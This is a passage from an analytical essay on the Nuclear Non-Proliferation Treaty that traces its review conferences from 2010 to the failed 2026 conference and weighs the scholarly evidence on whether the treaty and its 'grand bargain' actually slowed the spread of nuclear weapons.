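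Many non-nuclear governments blamed Washington for the conference's failure, and its refusal to stand by a text it had accepted five years earlier was the largest single cause. But Egypt and Iran also used procedure to take up time in which delegates might have found a compromise, and some of Egypt's non-aligned partners were unhappy with its tactics. The episode also showed that outcome documents were weak, because a new administration could abandon one without breaking the treaty and the other parties could only refuse to move on.

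### The 64-point plan of 2010

The 2010 conference began in better conditions. President Barack Obama had endorsed a world without nuclear weapons in Prague in 2009, and he and President Dmitry Medvedev signed New START a few weeks before delegates met. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an observer of several conferences recalls that applause broke out in the General Assembly hall when the final document passed.

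Libran Cabactulan of the Philippines, president of the 2010 conference, used a variation on Shaker's device. The parties could not agree on an account of the past five years, so the conference only took note of that part as the president's own summary. The consensus covered the plan for the future, which had 22 actions on disarmament, 24 on non-proliferation and 18 on peaceful uses. An early draft would have had the nuclear-weapon states begin consultations on disarmament by 2011 and would have called a conference in 2014 to agree on a timetable. Those states resisted, and the final text asked them only to report in 2014 on their progress.

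Under the plan, the UN Secretary-General and the three sponsors of the 1995 resolution would also convene a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The text named Israel as a state that should join the treaty. The United States did not block the text but criticised the reference to Israel the same day.

It is hard to judge how much of the plan governments carried out, because many of its actions only ask them to "continue" or "encourage" something. The clearest progress was on inspection and peaceful use. The number of states with an Additional Protocol in force rose from about 100 to more than 140, and the IAEA set up its fuel bank. On disarmament, New START took effect in 2011, and the United States and Russia met its limits by 2018. The five nuclear-weapon states began to meet regularly and submitted their reports in 2014, though the reports mostly restated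 existing policy. The parties made less progress on the promises they had made repeatedly since 1995.

| Subject | 1995 | 2000 | 2010 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Finish a treaty by 1996 | Bring it into force early | Nuclear-weapon states to ratify it | Finished in 1996 but still not in force |
| Fissile material for weapons | Start talks at once | Finish within five years | Start talks at once | No negotiations |
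| Elimination of arsenals | "Ultimate goal" | "Unequivocal undertaking" | Undertaking reaffirmed, with reports in 2014 | Large cuts, but no talks on elimination |
| Middle East | All states to join; a zone free of such weapons | Israel named | Conference in 2012 | Conference not held |

The last row, the 2012 conference on the Middle East, mattered most to the Arab states. The organisers chose Finland as host and a Finnish diplomat, Jaakko Laajava, to prepare the meeting, but Israel had not agreed to attend. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference would not take place that year. The Arab states had let the 1995 extension pass in return for the Middle East resolution, and the sponsors had now missed the first date set for acting on it.

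## Three review conferences without agreement: 2015, 2022 and 2026

Arab governments came to the 2015 review conference wanting a new date for the Middle East conference that its organisers had failed to hold in 2012. They left without one because the parties could not agree on a final text. The parties also failed to agree in 2022 and 2026, and Elbahtimy points out that they had never before failed three times in a row.

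### 2015: a deadline for the Middle East

In 2015 the Arab states no longer trusted the sponsors of the 1995 resolution to arrange the conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, so they wanted the UN Secretary-General to call it within 180 days. The final draft gave him until 1 March 2016 and let him go ahead even if Israel and its neighbours had not agreed on an agenda. On the last day the United States rejected the date as arbitrary, and Britain and Canada took its side. Israel is not a party to the treaty, so it could not vote or block consensus itself.

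The rest of the draft had little enthusiastic support. Non-aligned states had asked for a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons, but the text did not include one. By the end of the conference, 107 states had endorsed an Austrian pledge to work for a legal prohibition of the weapons, and many of them voted for the ban treaty two years later.

The Arab states also went to the General Assembly, where a majority can decide by vote. In 2018 it decided to convene a yearly conference on a Middle East zone. The conference had met six times by 2025, according to Rauf's *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), though Israel has stayed away. Both groups therefore got part of what the review conference had refused them, but the governments whose weapons they were trying to limit did not take part.

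### 2022: the power station at Zaporizhzhia

The pandemic delayed the next conference until August 2022. By then Russia had been at war with Ukraine for almost six months and had occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe. Towards the end of the first week, delegates learned that the plant had been shelled. According to the Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference*, the war concerned the treaty directly because Russia had violated the security assurances Ukraine received when it joined the treaty, and because IAEA inspectors now had to work in plants under military occupation.

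The final draft expressed concern about military activity around the plant and stressed that Ukrainian authorities should control it. It did not name Russia as the occupier, but Russia still objected on the last day, 26 August. No other government joined the objection.

Negotiators had already cut a good deal from the draft, including a call for the nuclear-weapon states to promise not to use nuclear weapons first and a moratorium on making fissile material for weapons, which China opposed. The draft still had 187 paragraphs reviewing the past and 102 about the future, according to *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026). One of them would have committed the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START before it expired in 2026.

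Without the war in Ukraine, the 2022 conference might well have produced a document, though a disappointing one. The Ploughshares Monitor's *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* (2022) accepts that Russia alone blocked the text but calls this "only part of the story", because deep rifts had prevented even modest progress from the start. Peace Magazine's *The Tenth NPT Review Conference* goes further, arguing that the conference would have failed on any of the dates the organisers had considered since 2020. That is hard to accept, because every delegation except Russia's let the text through, even though many resented that the nuclear-weapon states had neglected most of the disarmament steps they had promised.

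### 2026: from 13 pages to eight

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Its president, Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN, circulated his first draft on 6 May, in the middle of the second week, to avoid his predecessors' habit of producing one in the final week. The 13-page draft had 16 paragraphs of preamble and 91 of substance, and was far shorter than the 2022 text.

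Viet hoped that the three main committees would negotiate over this draft, but Elbahtimy reports that delegations instead submitted many amendments restating their national positions. The committees finished on 15 May with purely procedural reports. Viet issued a slightly longer revised draft on 17 May and invited comments on it paragraph by paragraph the following Monday. A United Nations transcript shows that the afternoon session began at the twelfth paragraph of the preamble, and by evening delegates had not reached the substance. This approach was bound to be slow, because a government that cares about one paragraph will usually give way only in return for something in another. On Tuesday Viet moved the talks behind closed doors.

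The draft he circulated on the night of 20 May had 45 substantive paragraphs, about half as many as the previous draft. In plenary the next day he asked delegates to consider whether they could accept each paragraph, rather than how it might be improved. At midnight, with one day left, he issued an eight-page final version.

Published accounts differ on the number of drafts. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), Viet told the closing meeting that he had put forward four versions. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, count five. Viet seems to have counted only the four revisions, not the first draft.

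The table shows what happened to the most contested subjects. Negotiators worked mostly in private, so the third column relies on observers and on diplomats who spoke to them.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Who reportedly opposed it | Final draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | A direct call on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor | United States | Nothing |
| North Korea | Concern about its weapons programme; denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula | Russia | Nothing |
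| Zaporizhzhia | The IAEA's five principles for keeping the plant safe | Russia | General wording on attacks against nuclear facilities |
| Nuclear sharing | A note that discussion of existing and new arrangements continues | Not reported | Nothing |
| Attacks on Iran's nuclear sites | "Grave concerns" | United States | General wording, as for Zaporizhzhia |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | To be maintained "at all times" | Russia | Talks on the risks and benefits of new technologies |
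| Reports by the nuclear-weapon states | Public questioning in every review cycle | The five | A private session, in the next cycle only |
| Test ban | Ratification and an end to testing | United States | Kept in large part |

Several less prominent passages on disarmament also disappeared. According to the United Nations, these included the urgency of disarmament, criticism of governments that enlarge or modernise their arsenals, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and a moratorium on producing fissile material. Viet also removed the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely. Non-nuclear states had used that principle since 1995 to answer the charge that they had given the five nuclear-weapon states permanent permission to keep their weapons.

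The paragraph on nuclear sharing shows how little the governments could agree to say. It concerned the American bombs in Europe, which the treaty's negotiators had agreed in 1967 not to mention. Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, quotes the version of 21 May, which merely noted "ongoing discussion" of such arrangements and recommended more dialogue. Even this was removed, and silence was again the only option every government could accept. Opponents of nuclear sharing took the removal as an attempt to erase the subject, although the deleted text had not criticised the European governments that host the bombs.

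The test ban fared better. Most states insisted on it against American objections, and the final draft stressed the need for the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the test-ban treaty, uphold their moratoriums on testing and support the treaty's monitoring system. Flatoff and Kimball count this as a success. Rauf is less impressed, because the final draft had dropped a sentence recognising an international norm against testing, as well as references to very small tests. The majority saved a request to ratify that the parties had already made in 2000 and 2010 without result, though saving it had some value at a time when the American president was threatening to test.

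Few delegations liked the outcome. Viet told the closing meeting that his goal had been "to make everyone equally unhappy" and that he thought he had made some progress. Japan and South Korea regretted the omission of North Korea, and European governments regretted the loss of the Zaporizhzhia principles. The Arab Group complained that none of its main demands on the Middle East had been kept. Mexico objected that dialogue among nuclear-armed states is not a disarmament measure.

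### The sentence on Iran

One paragraph in the final draft was in square brackets, which in diplomatic texts mark wording that the parties have not agreed. It expressed serious concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards agreements, without saying who had committed them, and called for a prompt return to compliance. It then emphasised "in this context" that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

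This was a compromise. Earlier versions had been harsher to both sides. The first draft referred to Iran's non-compliance and expressed grave concern at the attacks on its nuclear facilities. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026), Viet removed the sentence about the attacks in the 13 May revision, to Iran's displeasure. According to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026), the 21 May version dropped support for a "diplomatic solution" and a request for co-operation over undeclared material, and added the sentence with "never". He thought at the time that it might be a middle ground, since it stopped short of the condemnation that some Western and Gulf states wanted.

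Read literally, the sentence would add almost nothing to Iran's obligations, because Article II already forbids it to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Rauf reports that Iran's stated objection was that the text named only Iran and otherwise treated all parties equally. Iran also resented that the document mentioned its conduct but not the bombing of its inspected plants. The word "never" may have mattered too. Iran can end its existing promise by leaving the treaty, so a promise with no end date would commit it to more. The sentence was the United States' main goal at the conference. On the first day, its delegation had objected at length to Iran becoming a vice-president of the conference, a largely ceremonial post, and said that Iran could never be allowed to have a nuclear weapon.

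According to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball anonymously, the Americans insisted on keeping the sentence and Iran refused to accept it. Viet could have asked the conference to adopt the text with the sentence, forcing Iran to object in public, or without it, forcing the United States to do so. Instead, at about five o'clock on the last afternoon, he announced that the conference could not reach agreement and that he would not put the document forward.

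He later told reporters that "no one blocked consensus" and called the Iranian provision "a very important reason" for the failure, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). He said he had wanted to remain neutral. Rauf reports that China had suggested the course he took. In 2015 and 2022 the objecting governments had to speak up, so everyone knew whom to blame, but in 2026 each side could blame the other. The American delegate said that the United States had been ready to join a consensus on the final draft and that Iran had taken the treaty's members hostage. Iran's delegate accused the Western nuclear powers and their allies of a "manifest violation" of their disarmament obligations.

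Viet's decision spared two governments some embarrassment, but it also means nobody knows how many other objections there would have been. A public objection might have shown whether Iran or the United States stood alone. Without one, governments that might have been ready to pressure a lone objector had no one to pressure.

### How the five used Article VI

American negotiators working on the disarmament clause in 1967 worried that non-nuclear states would use review conferences to accuse the nuclear powers of failing to fulfil it. In 2026, the nuclear powers accused one another of this.

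Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state, devoted much of his opening statement to China's growing arsenal and to the American allegation, which China denies, that it conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020. He pointed out that all five nuclear-weapon states have responsibilities under Article VI, and said the United States had therefore proposed talks among several powers on arms control and strategic stability.

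Sun Xiaobo, who heads the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, answered on 29 April without naming the United States. He accused a "certain country" that he said had the largest arsenal of trying to pass its "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament to others, and said that China had no interest in such talks. Russia and China regretted that Washington had missed chances to negotiate a successor to New START, and urged it to consider Moscow's proposal to observe the treaty's limits for another year. The United States also asked for a new formula for dividing the conference's costs among the nuclear-weapon states, and China asked Washington to pay the $420,000 it already owed.

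Each government had a point that the others could not easily dismiss. The United States was right that Article VI binds all five nuclear-weapon states. China does have far fewer warheads to give up than the United States or Russia. (Sun was wrong about which country has the most. SIPRI estimates that Russia has more than the United States.) Russia had made the only offer that specified a number. But each of these arguments also excuses the government that makes it from moving first, and all of them can be true while no negotiations take place.

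The same five governments agreed more easily on what to delete, and by Flatoff and Kimball's account they worked together to remove any passage that would have committed them to specific action. Kimball adds that they forced out the word "negotiations" and any suggestion that even discussions were urgent. Chatham House describes the same effort and says the five also resisted mild requests to be more open about their arsenals. The text that remained called for "constructive dialogue on the basis of mutual respect", which "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

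The commitment in the draft was weaker than Article VI, which obliges the parties to pursue negotiations. The five nuclear-weapon states would have committed themselves only to a dialogue that might one day make discussions easier. The draft would not have changed the duty under Article VI, but its adoption by consensus would have helped a government that wanted to argue that such a dialogue was enough.

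It is less clear how far the five nuclear-weapon states acted together. The decisive sessions were private, and the evidence comes mostly from disarmament groups, which were critical of the five from the start. In the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), Daryl Kimball accuses them of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against other states but gives no example. Separate objections could explain part of the result. If Washington will not accept a reference to New START and Moscow will not accept one to North Korea, a conference president who needs the consent of both governments will drop both references. Rauf reports that Russia also demanded that the text refer to the "ultimate and complete elimination" of nuclear arsenals instead of their "total elimination". The non-nuclear states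 had spent 1995 to 2000 getting the word "ultimate" removed from that promise.

The five nuclear-weapon states did not agree on everything. The United States, Britain and France issued a joint statement on 21 May that encouraged talks among all five on transparency and on detecting nuclear tests of any size. Britain and France have ratified the test ban that the United States wanted to keep out of the text. According to Rauf, the American delegate said in his closing statement, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." Canada, an American ally, asked the nuclear-weapon states to honour their word.

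### Regional quarrels or weak drafts

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each of the three failures to deadlock over a single regional issue. He concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues, even if they cannot ignore them. Chatham House similarly argues that asking a consensus-based forum to take sides in a war almost guarantees deadlock.

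This account fits the last day of each conference well. In 2022 only Russia objected, and in 2026 the United States said it was ready to accept everything in the final draft. The account fits the longer record less well, since the parties agreed on a text in 1985 despite the war between Iran and Iraq, in 2000 despite a dispute over Iraq, and in 2010 despite a dispute over naming Israel.

In 1985 the dispute was between two states without nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a declaration. In 2015, 2022 and 2026, a nuclear-weapon state was either a party to the regional dispute or the protector of a party, and decided that winning the point mattered more than having a document. Calling these disputes regional hides the nuclear-weapon states' role in them. *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026) collects several experts'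 answers. Ankit Panda's is that the repeated failures reflect a longer fragmentation, driven mainly by discord among Russia, the United States and China.

The preparatory meeting of spring 2025 partly tests the view that regional quarrels are the whole problem, because it took place shortly before Israel and the United States bombed Iran. It failed as well, according to Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*. The dispute was over how to strengthen the review process. Differences on this among the nuclear-armed states, including China, came into the open on the last day and ended any hope of agreed recommendations on substance. The failure is only weak evidence against that view, since preparatory meetings had often failed to agree on substance in calmer years.

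Elbahtimy writes that the clashes over the Middle East in 2015 and Ukraine in 2022 "masked a wide disappointment" with drafts that many delegations thought weak, and he saw the same in 2026. He reports that by the final day, the deletions had made even the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether the conference adopted the draft. Wilfred Wan, who directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, agrees in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (2026). He thinks the attention to Iran concealed the shortcomings of an already modest draft that hid much wider disagreements.

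States disappointed over disarmament did not cause these failures. In 1990 Mexico chose to have no declaration rather than a weak one, but nobody followed its example in 2022, and no non-nuclear state is known to have threatened to reject the 2026 text over disarmament. Countries that had spent four weeks asking for stronger wording would probably have accepted the weak wording, as they had before.

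Weak drafts probably did leave delegations with less to lose if a conference failed. A president who needs everyone's agreement removes whatever any delegation cannot accept, which leaves little that anyone wants to defend. In May 2026 the United States and Iran each had a strong reason to hold out over one sentence, while the other delegations had little reason to use their influence to persuade them. In 2000 the New Agenda Coalition bargained for days in private because it stood to gain the "unequivocal undertaking". Nothing in Viet's eight-page draft mattered that much to any delegation, except perhaps the sessions on national reports, which he had to weaken on the last night.

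The two accounts are therefore compatible, but they lead to different advice. Goodman's remedy would mean leaving regional disputes out, and Viet had already done much of this by cutting the passages on North Korea, the Zaporizhzhia principles and the attacks on Iran. The final draft still had a section on the Middle East, but the last day's dispute was about the sentence on Iran's weapons. A president who removed that sentence too would still need the United States to agree. It would also be hard to persuade the Arab states to accept the remedy, because they let the treaty become permanent in 1995 in return for a resolution about their region. And some regional disputes are about whether a party is keeping its promises under the treaty, which is what a review conference is supposed to examine.

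### Whether a missing document matters

Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation, said in June 2026 that Russia did not regard the outcome as a tragedy. According to the news agency RIA Novosti, he said the treaty remains in force and all its parties had reaffirmed their commitment and agreed to another review cycle. Russia has an interest in this view because it blocked the previous conference's text. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who has no such interest, also reminded reporters that the legal obligations were unaffected, though she urged governments to take three failures "very seriously".

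Past experience supports a calm view of these failures. The treaty gained members after the 1990 review conference ended without agreement, and inspections, fuel contracts and export controls do not depend on an outcome document. Even Wan, who is worried about the treaty, writes that a document would not have addressed the main nuclear dangers.

Elbahtimy calls this line of argument "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty's strength comes from the political authority governments give it as well as from its text, and that parties that cannot agree even on basic principles are giving it less. Viet had warned before the conference that the treaty might lose its credibility if there was another failure, and afterwards said he was "concerned for the future health of the Treaty", as UN News (2026) reports. The American delegate suggested that the review conferences themselves might have lost their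 relevance. Wan fears that governments will stay in the treaty but stop paying attention to it. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the British research group BASIC, describes a more specific danger, which is that governments are coming to treat disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use as separate obligations instead of ones that support each other.

Six months after the conference, the parties were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026). UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published the paper on 25 November. Its finding is some evidence that Iran was not the only cause of the disagreements, since a dispute over one country's enrichment plants would not by itself divide the parties on all three.

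None of this shows that the lack of agreed documents has caused harm. The arms race, the end of New START and the war over Iran's programme would weaken confidence in the treaty whatever the delegates signed, and they at least partly explain the failures. The clearest loss is a requirement in the 2026 draft that the five nuclear-weapon states discuss their national reports with other parties in person at the next conference. This would have been a small step towards the accountability that non-nuclear states thought they had obtained in 1995.

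After the 2026 failure, the last agreed text is still that of 2010, in which the nuclear-weapon states reaffirmed their undertaking to eliminate their arsenals. Kimball says the 2026 draft would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010, but Rauf, who compared the last versions paragraph by paragraph, says it merely "recalled" them. If Rauf is right, governments that wanted to hold the nuclear-weapon states to their promise were better off without the new document. That advantage shrinks with time, because a promise that nobody has renewed for sixteen years is easier to call outdated.

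In the last hour the United States proposed adopting the seven paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal. Russia rejected it and China called it selective, since those paragraphs had been part of a package. Chatham House reports that Iran was also opposed. Viet found no consensus, so these paragraphs, the least controversial part of the draft, were not adopted either.

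The parties did agree on when to meet next. Viet had offered them a conference in 2030, to make up for the pandemic delay, or in 2031, to return to the normal interval. The Netherlands and thirty other states, most of them European, wanted 2030, with two preparatory meetings instead of three. They said this would put the conferences back on schedule, but Rauf, who helped draft the 1995 rules on review, saw it as an attempt to give the nuclear-weapon states less time under scrutiny. The proposal got little support. According to UN records, the twelfth conference will be held in New York in 2031, after preparatory meetings in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030.

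## Evidence on whether the bargain keeps states in the treaty

No party left the treaty over the failed conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026. Many diplomats credit the grand bargain for keeping states in the treaty, and warn that the treaty will unravel if the nuclear-weapon states don't keep their side of the bargain. This warning combines three claims: that the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, that it did so because non-nuclear states received something in exchange, and that states comply less when the other side breaks its promises. Any of these could be true without the next, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

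### Whether the treaty slowed the spread of weapons

Forecasters in the 1960s expected 20 to 25 states to have nuclear weapons before long, as Scheinman (2021) recalls. More than thirty states have explored acquiring them at some time, and nine now have them. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. South Africa built its bombs before it joined, and North Korea first tested after announcing its withdrawal.

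None of this proves that the treaty made a difference, since the forecasts may have been wrong. The larger problem is that governments choose whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* illustrates this with three imaginary countries. One never wanted the bomb and joins because it gives up nothing by doing so. Another wants the bomb but joins because of pressure from its allies and the offer of nuclear technology. In the third, a new government regrets that its predecessor joined but stays because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains only the last two, yet in the data all three are members without weapons, and all three have a reason to claim that they never wanted any.

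Statisticians have often disagreed because of this. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed thirteen quantitative studies. Six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), they try to deal with the selection problem directly. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then paired cases that were similar on this and other measures but where only one country had joined. If the pairs match, any remaining difference in behaviour should come from the treaty.

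As CSIS reports the results, non-members had an estimated 6.65 per cent yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons, nearly six times the 1.14 per cent for members. If these are yearly chances of starting a programme, the chance over ten years is about 50 per cent outside the treaty and 11 per cent inside it. Only a handful of the dozens of states still outside in the 1970s started weapons programmes, so the 50 per cent figure is probably too high, and the ratio between non-members and members is more useful than either figure alone.

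Fuhrmann and Lupu accept that they could not measure everything that makes a government want the bomb. They calculated that an unmeasured factor would need quite a large effect to reverse their finding. But the desire for the bomb, which governments try to hide, could have an effect that large. There are also few cases, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so recoding a handful can change a result. The study makes it likely that the treaty reduced proliferation, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

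Sceptics prefer to examine cases individually. Ford finds that states which ended weapons programmes mostly did so for other reasons, and that joining the treaty formalised the decision. South Africa's white government wanted to dispose of its weapons before handing over power. In Argentina and Brazil, military rule and the rivalry between the two armies ended. Libya wanted relief from sanctions, and Muammar Qaddafi feared sharing Saddam Hussein's fate. Ford still judges the treaty's net effect to be positive, because it makes cheating harder and more expensive, but he thinks its admirers overstate its benefits. He adds that apparent good standing can hide a weapons programme, as in Libya, where inspectors never detected one.

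This method can also miss some of the treaty's effect, because Ford mostly discusses countries that had a programme. The treaty may have mattered most to governments that never started one, and those left historians very little to study.

The treaty may also help states judge each other's intentions. Kaplow (2015) argues that a state credibly signals its intentions through its choice of which non-proliferation agreements to join. A government that accepts every inspection offered probably has little to hide, and one that refuses stands out. Kaplow, who has also defended the regime in a book, uses these choices to explain which states other governments punish, since enforcement is nearly always at their discretion. On this view, even a country that never wanted the bomb contributes by joining, because its neighbours can then worry less about it.

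### How the superpowers could afford to enforce it

If the treaty worked, it may have been for reasons other than the exchange. One older account describes the treaty as a grand bargain that most states accepted willingly, and another as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) combines the two using game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose.

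Their reasoning is that most states able to build a bomb prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, so they are willing to renounce the weapons if others do. A few want the bomb whatever anyone else does. If those few get it, their rivals have a reason to follow, and fewer states remain willing to renounce it.

The superpowers can stop the few by threatening them or withholding aid, but this costs money and damages relations with countries they need, so the size of the willing majority matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that coercing one state costs one unit and that each superpower would pay up to ten units to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If five states resist, the superpowers can split the cost and pay two and a half units each. If a hundred resist, each would have to pay fifty, and neither would.

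Each superpower also needs the other's cooperation. If only Washington restrained its friends, Moscow could gain by arming its own, or by protecting a country that Washington was trying to coerce. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement "collusion" because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and made certain other states bear its burdens. They think it could have come in the 1950s, but at that time each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons. After France became a difficult member of NATO and China quarrelled with Moscow, both superpowers concluded that nuclear-armed allies were harder to manage.

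Coe and Vaynman tested this against data on how the superpowers reacted when a state failed to join the treaty or comply with it. As they had predicted, both superpowers pressured reluctant states, and neither tried to help or reassure a country that was seeking the bomb. They infer that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, because the states that complied willingly did so expecting the superpowers to hold back the others.

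Reviewers in a scholarly forum disagreed about the history behind the model. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, present it as a persuasive union of the two older accounts. The historian Leopoldo Nuti objected that France and China were not the main cause. He argued that the Soviet Union feared a German bomb above all, and that once the two superpowers could strike each other equally easily, both wanted to settle Europe's borders and alliances. He also objected that the superpowers did not enforce the rule consistently. Moscow avoided criticising India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because India was a useful counterweight to China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan, and the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of the objection to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

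India and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, and both were valuable to a superpower, so Nuti's examples show that enforcement was weak against useful non-members. They are weaker evidence against the claim that neither superpower actively helped anyone to build a bomb, because tolerating a programme is cheaper and less dangerous than supplying one. But a model that depends on the willing majority trusting the enforcers does not easily explain why so few members followed India and Pakistan.

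The bargain in this model also differs from the one in diplomatic speeches, because willing states comply if other states do. The model would therefore work even if the nuclear-weapon states never gave up a warhead. Historians have similar doubts about the promise of peaceful nuclear technology. In Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015, *Forum, No. 8*), Eliza Gheorghe reports Dane Swango's finding that the United States gave up little by accepting Article IV and went on deciding about nuclear co-operation according to its wider interests, as it had before the treaty. Francis Gavin adds that it is unclear whether either superpower took Articles IV and VI very seriously.

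This is good evidence of how much the promises burdened the governments that made them, but much weaker evidence of how much they mattered to other states. A government can join a treaty hoping for something it never receives. Harries doubts that enough states would have signed without Article VI, but that concerns 1968, when nobody yet knew how the nuclear-weapon states would behave. The exchange may have helped persuade states to join without having much to do with why they stayed.

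### Protection and threats

The United States also had ways, independent of the treaty, to discourage other states from getting nuclear weapons. Gavin calls these "strategies of inhibition" and divides them into legal, coercive and reassuring ones. He argues that the United States sought to inhibit proliferation as consistently as it sought to contain communism, and that without these strategies there might be many more nuclear powers.

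Reassurance mainly meant a promise to defend an ally, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber (2014) found that states with such a guarantee were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire weapons of their own. According to Hunt's *The Nuclear Club*, when the Johnson administration reaffirmed its defence commitments in 1968, it stressed that allied restraint depended on them. The historian Hal Brands asks how much of the effect in front-line countries such as West Germany and South Korea came from the promise and how much from the American troops stationed there.

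Threats are harder to study because, when they work, there is little to observe. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that researchers underrate sanctions for this reason. Countries that depend on American trade and aid expect to be punished and don't start a programme, so sanctions are mostly imposed on countries with little to lose, where they usually fail. Taiwan and South Korea, which depended on the United States for their defence, gave up weapons efforts under American pressure. Hunt emphasises harsher methods, including cyberattacks, assassinations and invasion, and concludes that the regime kept the peace among rich states partly by moving violence to poorer ones.

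Each explanation suits some countries much better than others.

| What kept states from building weapons | Countries it fits | Countries it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Promises of disarmament and technology | Mexico and others that bargained hard for both | The same states later, still loyal after disappointment |
| Neighbours' restraint | Small states beside stronger members | Egypt, which stayed in although Israel stayed out |
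| Fear of punishment | Taiwan, South Korea | Pakistan, North Korea |
| A nuclear-armed protector | West Germany, Japan | Britain and France, which had one and still built the bomb |
| No wish for the bomb | Most members with little nuclear industry | Iraq and Libya |

The explanations also depend on one another. West Germany and Japan accepted the treaty because they had American protection, and their membership made it safer for their neighbours to join. A statistical model that assigns each cause a separate share of the effect will therefore misdescribe some of the most important cases.

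Unlike the exchange of promises, protection and threats both depend on American power and on some co-operation from America's rivals. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that a less favourable balance of power, polarised politics at home and a loss of legitimacy abroad are weakening the foundations of American non-proliferation policy. They expect the policy to influence other governments less even if Washington spends as much on it as before. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that an arms race among the United States, China and Russia would lead to unchecked proliferation.

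The dispute over Iran is the clearest sign that Russia and China have become less willing to help enforce the treaty. Both backed Iran's referral to the Security Council in 2006 and opposed it in September 2026. Coe and Vaynman's model applies to a world of two superpowers, and Julia Macdonald asked in her review whether China would ever want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. If it does not, the United States has to enforce the treaty alone, and a country under pressure can turn to China or Russia for help. On Coe and Vaynman's account, the vote over Iran was a worse sign for the treaty than the failed conference four months earlier.

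### Whether disarmament wins co-operation

In 2010 the Obama administration argued that taking disarmament seriously would win it wider support for measures against proliferation. Supporters and critics of this argument had mostly just asserted their views when the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined it in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012).

Disarmament could strengthen support for non-proliferation in several ways. Governments that feel cheated may withhold cooperation until the nuclear-armed states keep their side of the bargain. Large cuts may make nuclear weapons seem less useful and prestigious. Disarmament may also help officials who already favour stricter inspections to answer critics at home. However, governments decide about nuclear weapons mainly on the basis of nearby threats, which American reductions do not remove. Ford warns that deep cuts could also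 unsettle allies under American protection. And a government that refuses inspections for commercial reasons has an incentive to complain about Article VI instead, because that sounds more principled.

Knopf weighed the logic of these arguments and concluded that disarmament should help modestly, and more with some goals than with others. That seems right. The argument is weak as a prediction about which governments will build bombs, but more plausible about ordinary diplomatic decisions, such as whether to accept an extra inspection agreement or enforce an expensive sanction against a country with which the government has no quarrel.

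Other scholars looked for the link in data. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) introduced a collection of studies on how the arsenals and policies of nuclear-armed states affect the spread of weapons to other states. Kroenig's *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2016) then compared the size of the American arsenal since 1945 with other states' decisions to explore, pursue or acquire weapons, with exports of sensitive nuclear technology, and with votes on proliferation in the Security Council. It found no relationship between arsenal size and any of these, and argued that governments decide these matters on other security and economic grounds.

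There are good reasons to doubt that this settles it:

- The size of the American arsenal in a given year is the same for every country, so the test has only one new value a year to work with. It fell fastest around the end of the Cold War, when nearly everything else in world politics was changing too.
- Washington kept most of the yearly totals secret until 2010. Foreign governments could hardly respond to a number they did not know.
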